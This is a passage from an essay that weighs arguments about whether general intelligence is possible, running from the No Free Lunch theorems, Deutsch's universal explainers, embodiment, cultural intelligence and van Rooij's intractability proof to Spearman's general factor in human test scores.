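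LeCun told Manyika that, because of these theorems, any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so a completely general intelligence can never exist.

### Why the actual world is different

The proof gives every possible labelling equal weight, and the result changes if some are more likely than others. Suppose neighbouring points usually have the same label. TTT and FFF each have a 30% chance, the four labellings in which the label changes once have a 10% chance each, and TFT and FTF never occur. The learner that repeats the label of point 2 is now right 80% of the time, and the one that predicts the opposite is right 20%.

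But unequal weights alone don't favour any particular learner. If TFT and FTF had the 30% chances and TTT and FFF never occurred, the two scores would swap. Wolpert (2020) makes this point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* against people who dismiss the theorems because real problems are not equally likely. He used equal weights to show that a learner succeeds only if its assumptions match the problems it meets, not to describe how likely real problems are.

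So it matters what regularities the world has and whether one learner could suit most of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems from very different fields share a bias towards simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which Legg and Hutter call K. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. At most one in 1,024 binary strings of any given length has a program 11 or more bits shorter than the string. An average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely over data without useful patterns, from which nobody could learn anything.

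Goldblum and colleagues then checked whether real data are like this. They trained neural networks on tables and photographs, and used the networks to compress the labels they were learning to predict. For most datasets, the compressed labels took up far less space than random labels would, even counting the space needed to store the network.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images whose neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still learned to make good predictions. The assumption about pixels could not have helped, and the researchers attribute almost all of the success to the networks' preference for simple rules. This preference is an inductive bias, something that leads a learner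 to favour some answers over others before it has seen the data.

Language models showed the same bias. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random parameters, produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would. The tendency towards simplicity therefore comes partly from the networks' design, not only from their training text.

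This is good evidence that one kind of learner can suit many different kinds of problems. However, people collected those datasets because they expected to find something worth predicting in them. LeCun could reply that the experiments covered only problems humans had noticed, where he would expect to find patterns humans can use.

The evidence also doesn't refute the theorems. Wolpert imagines two scientists choosing between several methods of prediction. One tests the methods on held-back data and picks the best, while the other runs the same tests and picks the worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, they do equally well. Every scientist would side with the first, but Wolpert says nobody has formally stated what this preference assumes about the world. He also objects that earlier attempts to refute the theorems with ideas like Kolmogorov complexity assumed that simple worlds were more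 likely.

Wolpert is right that only experience can support that assumption. This is David Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify the belief that past patterns will continue, and it applies to every science. But experience is enough to decide whether intelligence can be general. An ability that works on nearly all the problems in the world would be general in any useful sense, even if it failed in worlds without patterns.

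In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe more exactly when the theorem for search applies. When all the problems in a set are equally likely, every algorithm does equally well on them only if shuffling the values of any problem produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if someone cut a map of the Alps into small squares and shuffled them, the result would not look like any mountain range, and walking uphill would no longer be a good way to find a summit.

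Worst cases can mislead in the same way when a problem has a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that planning becomes intractable if an agent must handle every possible environment, and LeCun gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest, using methods that avoid checking most routes. These methods do not make every case easy, but a problem can be solvable even when it has too many possible answers to check one by one.

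The theorems establish that generality is always relative to a class of problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise argues that no notion of general learning holds for every distribution of tasks. Anyone who calls a system general should therefore say which class of problems they mean. Hassabis had conceded nearly as much. LeCun is right that a system can learn only a tiny share of all possible tasks, but that share could still include every problem that anyone will ever need to solve.

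### Whether a specialist beats a generalist

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They apply the same reasoning to realistic cases, and expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse than a specialist at each. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its great advance by concentrating on that one problem. They see the same pattern in nature, where an organism suited to many environments is rarely the best adapted to any of them.

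The argument assumes that training on one task does not help with the others. Suppose instead that each of 20 tasks requires 90 units of training in shared skills, such as reading and basic reasoning, and 10 units in the task itself. Twenty specialists trained separately would need 2,000 units in total. A single system would learn the shared skills once and need only 90 + 20 × 10 = 290 units. If the tasks had nothing in common and each took 100 units, the single system would also need 2,000.

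A specialist with all 290 units to itself could still use the 190 left over to improve at its own task, where it would probably outperform the generalist. So Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right that the best protein-folding program will do nothing else. But someone who needs all 20 tasks done with 290 units should choose the generalist, because 20 specialists would get 14.5 units each, which is not enough even for the shared part.

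Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they warn that it can also do harm. This harm, known as negative transfer, occurs when tasks compete for space in the same network or require opposite changes to its settings. In the example above, if interference added 100 units to what each task requires, the generalist would need 2,290 units, more than the specialists. Only experiments can show how much structure real tasks share and how much they interfere with each other.

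Certain large models process each piece of text with only some of their parts, called experts. Supporters of this view see that as a sign of specialisation. However, the experts need not match what people would call a task. Mistral AI's researchers examined its Mixtral model in 2024 and found no obvious link between the subject of a text and the experts that processed it. The experts also share the rest of the network, including the part that selects them.

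A general system could also consist of specialists and a good way of choosing between them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a program tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked the best one, that model's error on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. No human expert would have to match the model to the problem, although someone would still have to supply the models.

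The history of AI gives some support to each side. Goldblum and colleagues point out that engineers once built separate kinds of program for images, speech and text, and now use much the same kind of network, the transformer, for all of them. But engineers can train one transformer on proteins and another on legal documents, so models can share a design without sharing abilities. LeCun hopes for something in between. He told Manyika that scientists might train one generic model on data from many sources, then adjust it for a particular experiment with only a little data. The resulting model would be a specialist, but most of its knowledge would have come from general training.

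## The view that humans already have the highest kind of generality

LeCun thinks people can learn only a tiny share of all possible tasks. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks nothing in the universe could understand more than people can. Like Hassabis, he starts from Turing machines, but he draws a much stronger conclusion. He thinks a mind either can create explanations or cannot, and that since people can, there is no higher level for a machine to reach.

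Deutsch made this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and has returned to it several times. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he writes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove.

### Universal computers

An adding machine can only add, however fast it runs. A computer can do far more, but the parts it needs are simple. One is the NAND gate, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Two NAND gates can test whether both inputs are 1, and three can test whether at least one is. With enough of them, an engineer can build a circuit for any rule that turns a fixed number of 0s and 1s into an answer.

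If the machine also has a memory and can choose its next step according to the last result, it is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine could do this. No computer has a higher kind of generality. A new laptop is faster than an old one, but the old one could do the same computations slowly with enough memory.

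Deutsch extended this idea to physical objects. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he writes that a program could in principle imitate whatever the laws of physics require an object to do, in as much detail as anyone wants. *David Deutsch on Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* quotes him as saying that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. His proof depends on quantum theory being right about the physical world, and if it is, a computer could imitate a brain.

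### From computing to explaining

Deutsch conjectures that explaining has a threshold too. According to *Book Review*, a summary of his book, he counts an explanation as good if it accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter while her daughter Persephone was in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different grief would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because changing its details would make it fail. It also correctly implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. Deutsch calls a mind that can create such explanations without limit a universal explainer, and he thinks every person is one.

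Turing's proof does not establish that humans already have the highest kind of generality. A laptop without a chess program can't play chess, even though it could run one. Similarly, a brain might be able to run the program needed to understand some theory but never acquire that program. People acquire new programs by learning, and the way they learn could have limits.

A person may also be able to run a program without understanding it. Suppose someone works through a machine's program by hand, at one step per second. If the machine takes 10^15 steps per second, one second of its work would take the person about 32 million years. At the end, the person might have no idea what the steps were about, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. A commenter makes this objection in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, and says that any understanding would belong to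 the person and the pencil together.

Deutsch has separate arguments about explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch replies in the book that if the limit is speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper already do. If the limit is anything else, he thinks Rees is in effect appealing to the supernatural.

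In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch what could prove this view wrong. Deutsch said that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory, but that every proposed limit is a bad explanation. Anyone can claim that a problem is beyond us, so the claim needs a reason. Mathematicians have given one for some limits by proving that no method can settle every mathematical question. Deutsch said that even if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could calculate, physicists could still understand its properties.

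This is good advice for researchers, who should not give up on a problem just because someone calls it a mystery. But a limit can exist before anyone can explain it, just as rats were unable to understand prime numbers long before there were biologists to explain why.

Deutsch also argues from prehistory. Early humans learned to make clothes and campfires by copying their elders, and he thinks nobody can copy such complex behaviour without guessing what each action is for. No other living ape can do this. He concludes that people could already create explanations, but that for hundreds of thousands of years their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nobody invented anything. If he is right, there was a large step from apes to people, but there could still be another step above people. In his book he only "tentatively" assumes that abilities such as explaining and consciousness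 arrive together in one jump.

He also expected AI to arrive in a jump, and did not think better chatbots would bring it closer. Language models have instead improved gradually at more and more tasks. Either they are still not explaining, or explaining comes in degrees.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume believed human minds do. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, so anything that only atoms explain would always puzzle it. The puzzle would come entirely from the mind's limits, since there is nothing supernatural about atoms.

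McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences. But introspection reveals only the experiences, not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain reveals cells and signals, and he argues that explaining these only ever requires more physical properties. He concludes that neither method could lead us to the property that explains experience. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor writes that we might be not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way". Deutsch could accept the first possibility if it meant only a lack of speed or memory, but he has to deny the second.

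The linguist Noam Chomsky answers Deutsch directly in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014). He grants that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but points out that an infinite search can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, for example, but none of them is Greek. His logic is right, since someone could list even numbers forever without reaching 7. Scientists could likewise keep finding new explanations forever without explaining consciousness.

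Chomsky expects human thought to have limits because humans are animals. The genes that allow us to grow arms also prevent us from growing wings, and he sees no reason why thought should be different. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he asks whether people are supposed to be "some kind of angels". But he notes that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using instruments. Aircraft similarly let us fly without wings, so a limit in our biology need not be a limit on what we can do.

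Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) develop this reply in *The end of science*. They distinguish a bare brain from one aided by writing, mathematics, computers and other people. They imagine extraterrestrials who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time. The visitors would have been wrong, although human biology has not changed much since. They argue that, because nobody knows what aids people will invent, McGinn and Chomsky would have to show that no combination of aids could ever help. They think science is more likely to slow down gradually than to stop abruptly.

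This is a fair reply to McGinn, who is very confident about what people will never know. It gives less support to Deutsch, because he claims there is no limit at all, and a lack of proof for the opposing view does not show that he is right.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) also distinguishes having a true theory from grasping it intuitively. For example, mathematicians can calculate that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners but probably can't picture one. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn has shown at most that we would never intuitively grasp the true theory of consciousness, and that we might still have it.

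Having a theory might be enough for science, but Deutsch's view requires that people can also understand it. He would presumably say that physicists understand quantum mechanics, however strange it feels, because they can use it to explain things. But if people had a true theory that only machines could use to explain things, he would be wrong.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

McGinn describes a series of minds in which monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp some things that monkeys cannot. If humans are just one more member of this series, there could easily be minds above ours. Bostrom uses the same comparison to describe quality superintelligence.

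Deutsch thinks the series has a single break, between people and all other animals. Boudry and colleagues compare other animals to adding machines and people to universal computers. The gap between an adding machine and a computer is enormous, but it doesn't imply that there is another such gap above the computer. Both sides therefore expect chimpanzees to fail at quantum theory, so their failure doesn't support either side.

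Deutsch's claim about apes' brains is more of a problem for him. He told Patel that someone could probably install a human mind in an ape by making intricate changes to its nerve cells, even though apes have much less memory. If so, an ape's brain is already capable of running a mind that explains things, but apes don't explain anything, so having the right hardware is clearly not enough.

Deutsch also argues that if people lacked a part of the brain needed for a certain kind of insight, engineers could add a device that sent the same signals. This may be true, but similar additions would allow a chimpanzee to understand quantum theory, and nobody would conclude that chimpanzees already have our kind of generality. Deutsch needs to show that people could learn to understand everything without anyone rebuilding their brains.

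### Limits in principle and in practice

Suppose a machine thinks a million times faster than a person. Work that takes the machine one day would take the person a million days, or about 2,700 years. Ten thousand people could do it in 100 days if they could divide it perfectly, but they could not share out steps that each depend on the one before.

Limited memory could also keep people from understanding some theories. The psychologist Nelson Cowan has estimated that people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. Imagine a theory about 300 genes in which the effect of each gene depends on all the others. A biologist who spent a minute on each of the 44,850 pairs of genes would finish in about 19 working weeks, but she would never have considered more than a few genes together. If the genes fell into a few groups whose members behaved alike, she could think about the groups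 instead. Otherwise, she might never grasp the theory in practice, even if she could in principle.

Deutsch answers that any technology that speeds up machines can also speed up human thought. Perhaps it will, but so far faster computers have not made people read faster. Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory. Someone who did most of their thinking on added hardware would also be very different from anyone alive today, so Deutsch's claim would then be that machines could not surpass people who had become much more like machines.

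In Deutsch's sense, a person can be able to do something in principle and still never do it. Patel said that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, although they might first have to learn much of a different culture. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

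On some problems, even a great advantage in speed achieves little. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes proofs by Patricia Rich and colleagues about a scientist who tries to infer how a mind works from its behaviour. Even with a limit on the explanation's length, finding one that fits the data is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that avoids an explosion in running time as the problem grows. If each extra unit of length doubles the time, a machine a million times faster than a person can manage only about 20 more units in the same time, because 2^20 is roughly a million. People and machines might therefore get stuck at similar points on such problems.

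### A theory that nobody could follow

Deutsch's view rules out a machine with ideas that people could never understand, whatever help they had, but it allows for one that does a century of human thinking in under an hour. Whether people could eventually understand that machine's plans might not matter to a company competing with it or a government trying to control it.

The best evidence against Deutsch would be a correct proof or theory that no human could learn to follow, even with patient teachers and many years of study. People could know that such a proof was correct, because a program like Lean can check a proof that nobody understands. But great length alone would not be enough. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove a result about whole numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. Reading it at 1,000 characters a minute, without sleep, would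 take about 380,000 years. Yet each step is simple and mathematicians understand the method, so only a lack of time stops a person from following the whole proof.

A fairer test would slow the machine to human speed and give it no more memory than a person with a notebook. Suppose the machine could still use the theory to solve new problems and teach it to other machines with the same limits, while the best human students failed for decades to learn it. Their failure would be hard to explain by differences in speed or memory.

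Deutsch could still say that the students came from the wrong culture or that the machine taught them badly, but these explanations would become less convincing as more students and teachers failed. If the students kept succeeding, each theory they mastered would support his view without proving it, because they might fail to understand the next one.

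## The view that intelligence depends on a living body and a society

Hubert Dreyfus thought it was wrong to start, as Deutsch does, by treating a mind as a program that any computer with enough memory could run. *Towards a Hierarchical Model of Consciousness, Intelligence, Mind and Body* quotes Dreyfus as writing in 1972 that people differ from programmed machines in having "an involved self-moving body", not a separate soul. Some other critics argue that even a person with a body achieves little without a society, and others that human behaviour is too complicated for any machine to learn from examples. These arguments are independent and have different weaknesses.

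### Skilled coping

A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver changes gear by the sound of the engine while talking to a passenger, without thinking of any rule. Dreyfus called this practised way of acting skilled coping, and he thought most intelligent behaviour was like it. Many AI researchers of his time assumed that experts still follow rules unconsciously and that programmers could write those rules down. Dreyfus replied that a rule does not specify every situation in which it applies. "Keep 50 metres from the car in front" is bad advice in a traffic jam, and a further rule about traffic jams would have exceptions of its own. He thought people avoid this endless series of rules because they have bodies, needs and years of practice, so a driver simply sees that a situation calls for braking.

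He was largely right about programs made of rules. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which relied on rules that specialists had written. These systems often failed in new situations because the specialists had also been using common sense without realizing it, and so never wrote it down.

Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. Dreyfus accepted that this avoided part of his objection, but he suspected that a network would need a body and needs like ours to generalise as we do. After a few visits to restaurants, a child expects food at the next one, but not the same number of chairs. Both expectations might fit the child's experience equally well, but food matters more than chairs to a child who gets hungry.

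Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the belief that "intelligence is all in the brain" among four fallacies about AI. She cites research suggesting that the parts of the brain used for thinking are richly connected to those that control perception and movement, and that people base many abstract concepts on physical ones, as when we say that prices rise or that a friend is warm. She also thinks emotions and even biases help make human intelligence possible. She therefore doubts Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal, as in his example of a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips.

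This evidence about human thought suggests that evolution built abstract thinking out of older systems for seeing and moving, but engineers may be able to build it differently. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, gives a more cautious version of Mitchell's view. She thinks intelligence is hard to understand without considering the brain's body and surroundings, but she doesn't think anything beyond the brain is responsible for it. Someone could agree with that and still expect a machine without a body to do well.

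People who lack one kind of bodily experience provide a more direct test. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues asked adults who had been blind from birth to compare the meanings of verbs such as "peek", "stare" and "sparkle". Their judgements were very similar to those of sighted people, so they had presumably learned a lot about seeing from conversation. This shows that language can make up for one missing sense, but a system trained only on text would need language to make up for all of them, which the study didn't test.

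A functionalist would reply to Dreyfus that only the body's role matters, and that a robot or a simulated body could play that role. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a drone-racing program trained mostly in a simulator, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. However, Swift had practised on that course, and a racecourse is much more predictable than a street or a kitchen. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who attributed the difficulty of such places to the billion years of evolution behind human perception and movement. If he is right, living things have a very long head start over machines, but this doesn't mean they have something that machines cannot have.

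### How organisms decide what is relevant

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues go further than Dreyfus and argue that organisms do something no algorithm can fully capture. They distinguish small worlds from large ones. Chess is a small world because its rules specify every piece and legal move in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody can list everything that might matter, so an animal has to work out what is relevant before it can start solving a problem. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization.

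Suppose someone wakes up in a burning house and notices 50 things, including the smoke, a window, a wet towel and a ringing phone. Any combination of them might matter, and checking all 2^50 combinations at a million a second would take about 36 years. People use rules of thumb to shorten the search, but recognising which rule suits the situation also depends on what is relevant. If a program treats that choice as another search, it needs another list of options, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues add that the original list could never be complete and that relevant things share no property that a program could look for.

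Jaeger and colleagues think organisms escape the regress because organisms have goals of their own. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself from materials around it and dies if it stops, so some things are good or bad for it. Machines have only the goals that people give them. The researchers argue that nothing can be relevant to a system unless something matters to it.

But a system can work out what is relevant to someone else's goal. A lawyer can find the one useful document in a thousand boxes for a client whose aims she does not share. The regress also has to stop somewhere in organisms, and evolution plausibly explains how, since animals that paid attention to the wrong things left fewer descendants. Training may do something similar for neural networks. For each new text, a language model calculates how much weight to give each earlier word when predicting the next one, and training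 has adjusted those calculations until they work well.

Jaeger and colleagues would say that engineers set up this small world by deciding that the model should take in text and produce more of it. That is true, but text describes an enormous range of things that people have found relevant.

Their conclusion is also more modest than it first appears, because they accept that algorithms can imitate parts of the process and claim only that something will always be left out. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but computers routinely prove theorems despite that limit. The practical importance of the gap depends on how much an algorithm misses, which their argument gives no way to estimate. They also hold that bacteria realize relevance, which would mean that bacteria have an ability language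 models lack. Since language models can help with mathematical research and bacteria can't, it is unclear how much this ability has to do with the intelligence that people hope or fear machines will have.

### Culture and the isolated mind

In 2017 François Chollet published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines would improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes and answers it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

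Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and that people are wrong to imagine intelligence as a brain in a jar. He points out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He adds that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He thinks civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, but that no single person or machine could build an AI more intelligent than itself.

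Research on cumulative culture, the process by which each generation adds to what it learned from the last, supports much of this view. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better on tasks that involved learning from others or communicating with them. The human advantage at that age therefore seems to consist largely of social skills.

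Groups can also improve a technology that none of their members understands. In a 2019 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked volunteers to move weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each volunteer saw the last two settings the previous person had tried and the speeds they produced. The wheels became faster from one volunteer to the next, but the last volunteers understood the physics no better than the first.

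In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human brains stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years while techne grew enough for people to develop vaccines. This counts against Bostrom's view that humanity owes its dominance to the ingenuity of human brains.

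### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky answers that the same reasoning would show that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who also depend on their surroundings. He argues that we can't infer what a different brain could do from the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket. Human brains are so alike that the careers of people with high IQs are also little evidence about a mind that is far larger or a million times faster.

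He also disputes the conclusions drawn from children who grew up without human company. An animal raised in the dark develops poor visual areas in its brain, but he does not infer that all the information needed for sight comes from outside. Visual development could have evolved to depend on light because light was reliably present, and human development could have evolved to depend on company for the same reason. The evidence from isolated children is also weak, because there are few of them and most suffered severe neglect.

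His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. People had developed their knowledge of the game over many centuries, and even the most talented player could not have rediscovered all of it alone. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human. This refutes the claim that a lone system can never surpass what a culture has built up. But a computer can play millions of games of Go, and the rules always determine who has won. Medical researchers, by contrast, have to wait for patients to get better or worse. A faster mind would help them plan better trials, but it could not make the patients respond sooner.

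Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, beat thousands of opponents who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess masters. He takes this as a sign that human brains work together inefficiently, partly because speech is slow. However, Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so both sides drew on the same culture.

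That is also the main difficulty with using Chollet's argument against machines. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so they are not isolated minds. One objection, from a February 2026 article in The Conversation, is that about 80% of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. Much practical knowledge, such as how a good cheesemaker judges a curd by touch, isn't written down in any language. These are real gaps, but every person has larger ones, since nobody speaks even 100 languages well.

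The article also claims that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate or negotiate meaning. Experiments had already cast doubt on this. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues put language models into groups of up to 200 and repeatedly paired them to choose names, rewarding them when their choices matched. The groups settled on a shared name, although each model could see only its own recent rounds. The same year, Anthropic reported that a team of its models had scored 90% higher than a single model on the company's own test of research tasks, although the team used far more computation. These results show that machines can coordinate and divide up work, but not that they can sustain a culture over generations.

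### Whether learning human behaviour is computationally intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a kind of computation. They argue that nobody could reproduce it by learning from data, because the learning would take too long. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

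- The engineer can repeatedly draw error-free examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
- The engineer can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that would do the job exists, and it fits into the computer's memory.
- The engineer needs only a small chance of finding a program that does slightly better than random choice.

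The last condition has an exact form. Let B be the set of all possible actions, and B_s the set of actions that would be human-like in situation s. A program A succeeds if, over the situations it meets,

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. If 50 of 1,000 possible actions are human-like, a program that chooses at random succeeds 5% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, a program would need to succeed only 5.01% of the time.

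The proof starts from a different problem, in which someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. They know that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they have to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Anyone could run that method on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise none does. Dr Ingenia's method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which nearly all computer scientists believe is impossible.

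Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be nothing like a human mind, however impressive it seems. They call such systems "decoys" because they think psychologists who study them will form a distorted picture of people. Van Rooij repeats the warning in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, saying that scientists cannot treat AI as a "cheat code".

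Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof is not about human behaviour. The argument requires Dr Ingenia's method to succeed on labelled strings that could follow almost any pattern a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour is highly structured; for example, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn how people behave and still fail on the strings.

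Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to photographs instead of human behaviour. The proof would then imply that no program can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, although programs have done this since 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Some problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, are intractable in the worst case but not in every case, so van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

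This objection seems decisive against the proof, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. He suggests that a better proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for a learner's inductive biases. Children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, presumably because they are born with suitable biases. Experiments are needed to tell whether engineers can find biases that work as well.

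### Searle on understanding

In John Searle's Chinese room, a man gives perfect answers by following rules for symbols. Searle accepts that the answers are perfect and denies only that following the rules amounts to understanding. He wrote that a machine could think, even an artificial one, if it had "internal causal powers equivalent to brains". He thought a robot body would not help, because signals from a camera would just give the man more symbols to process. His argument therefore matters here only if intelligence requires understanding as well as performance. If it does, a machine could outdo every scientist and still not be intelligent.

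### How the expectations have fared

If intelligence needs a body, systems trained mostly on text should do badly at anything that requires common sense. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest things for machines. By 2025 GPT-4.5 was passing for human in written conversation. Progress on driving has been closer to what she expected, if LeCun is right about self-driving cars. Conversation and physical skill have turned out to be more separable in machines than one would expect from her argument.

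Jaeger and colleagues would expect machines to struggle when nobody has framed the problem for them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not count against this view, because the problem was already famous and a mathematician guided the work. A system that repeatedly found important new questions without such guidance would be much stronger evidence against it.

The proof also fits Chollet's view that intelligence belongs to a civilisation, because Claude could draw on centuries of mathematics. But this doesn't limit machines to the human level, since a machine can use what a civilisation knows and then add to it.

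Van Rooij and colleagues predict that careful tests will keep revealing differences between AI systems and people. This prediction has held up fairly well, although their proof has not. For example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison that found such differences in judgements about news sources. However, a machine does not have to resemble people to outperform them. Deep Blue won at chess by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no human player could do.

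## Does the general factor in human test scores reflect a single capacity?

The best-known evidence that human intelligence is a single capacity is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Anyone who describes the brain as "a system of systems", as Goldfeder and colleagues do, has to explain this pattern. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, only some of which involve a single capacity.

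In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman reported experiments at a village school in Berkshire and at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. At the preparatory school he collected examination results in four subjects and a ranking of the boys' musical talent. He also played the boys pairs of notes and asked them to write down which was higher. The table gives the correlations he found. Later researchers calculated the bottom row from them.

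| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Every correlation is positive, even the one between classics and telling two notes apart. However, the figures for pitch come from a very small sample, the 22 boys who took music lessons.

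A loading is the correlation between a test and the general factor. If the factor is the only thing two tests have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and maths the product is 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72, and Spearman observed 0.70. Factor analysis finds the loadings that bring all these products as close as possible to the observed correlations. Here the largest difference is about 0.06, so one factor fits well.

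Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores (a measure of how much people's scores differ) that the factor accounts for. That share is 56% for maths and averages 63% across the six columns. In modern sets of tests it is usually 40 to 50%, so *g* does not account for roughly half of the variance in a typical test.

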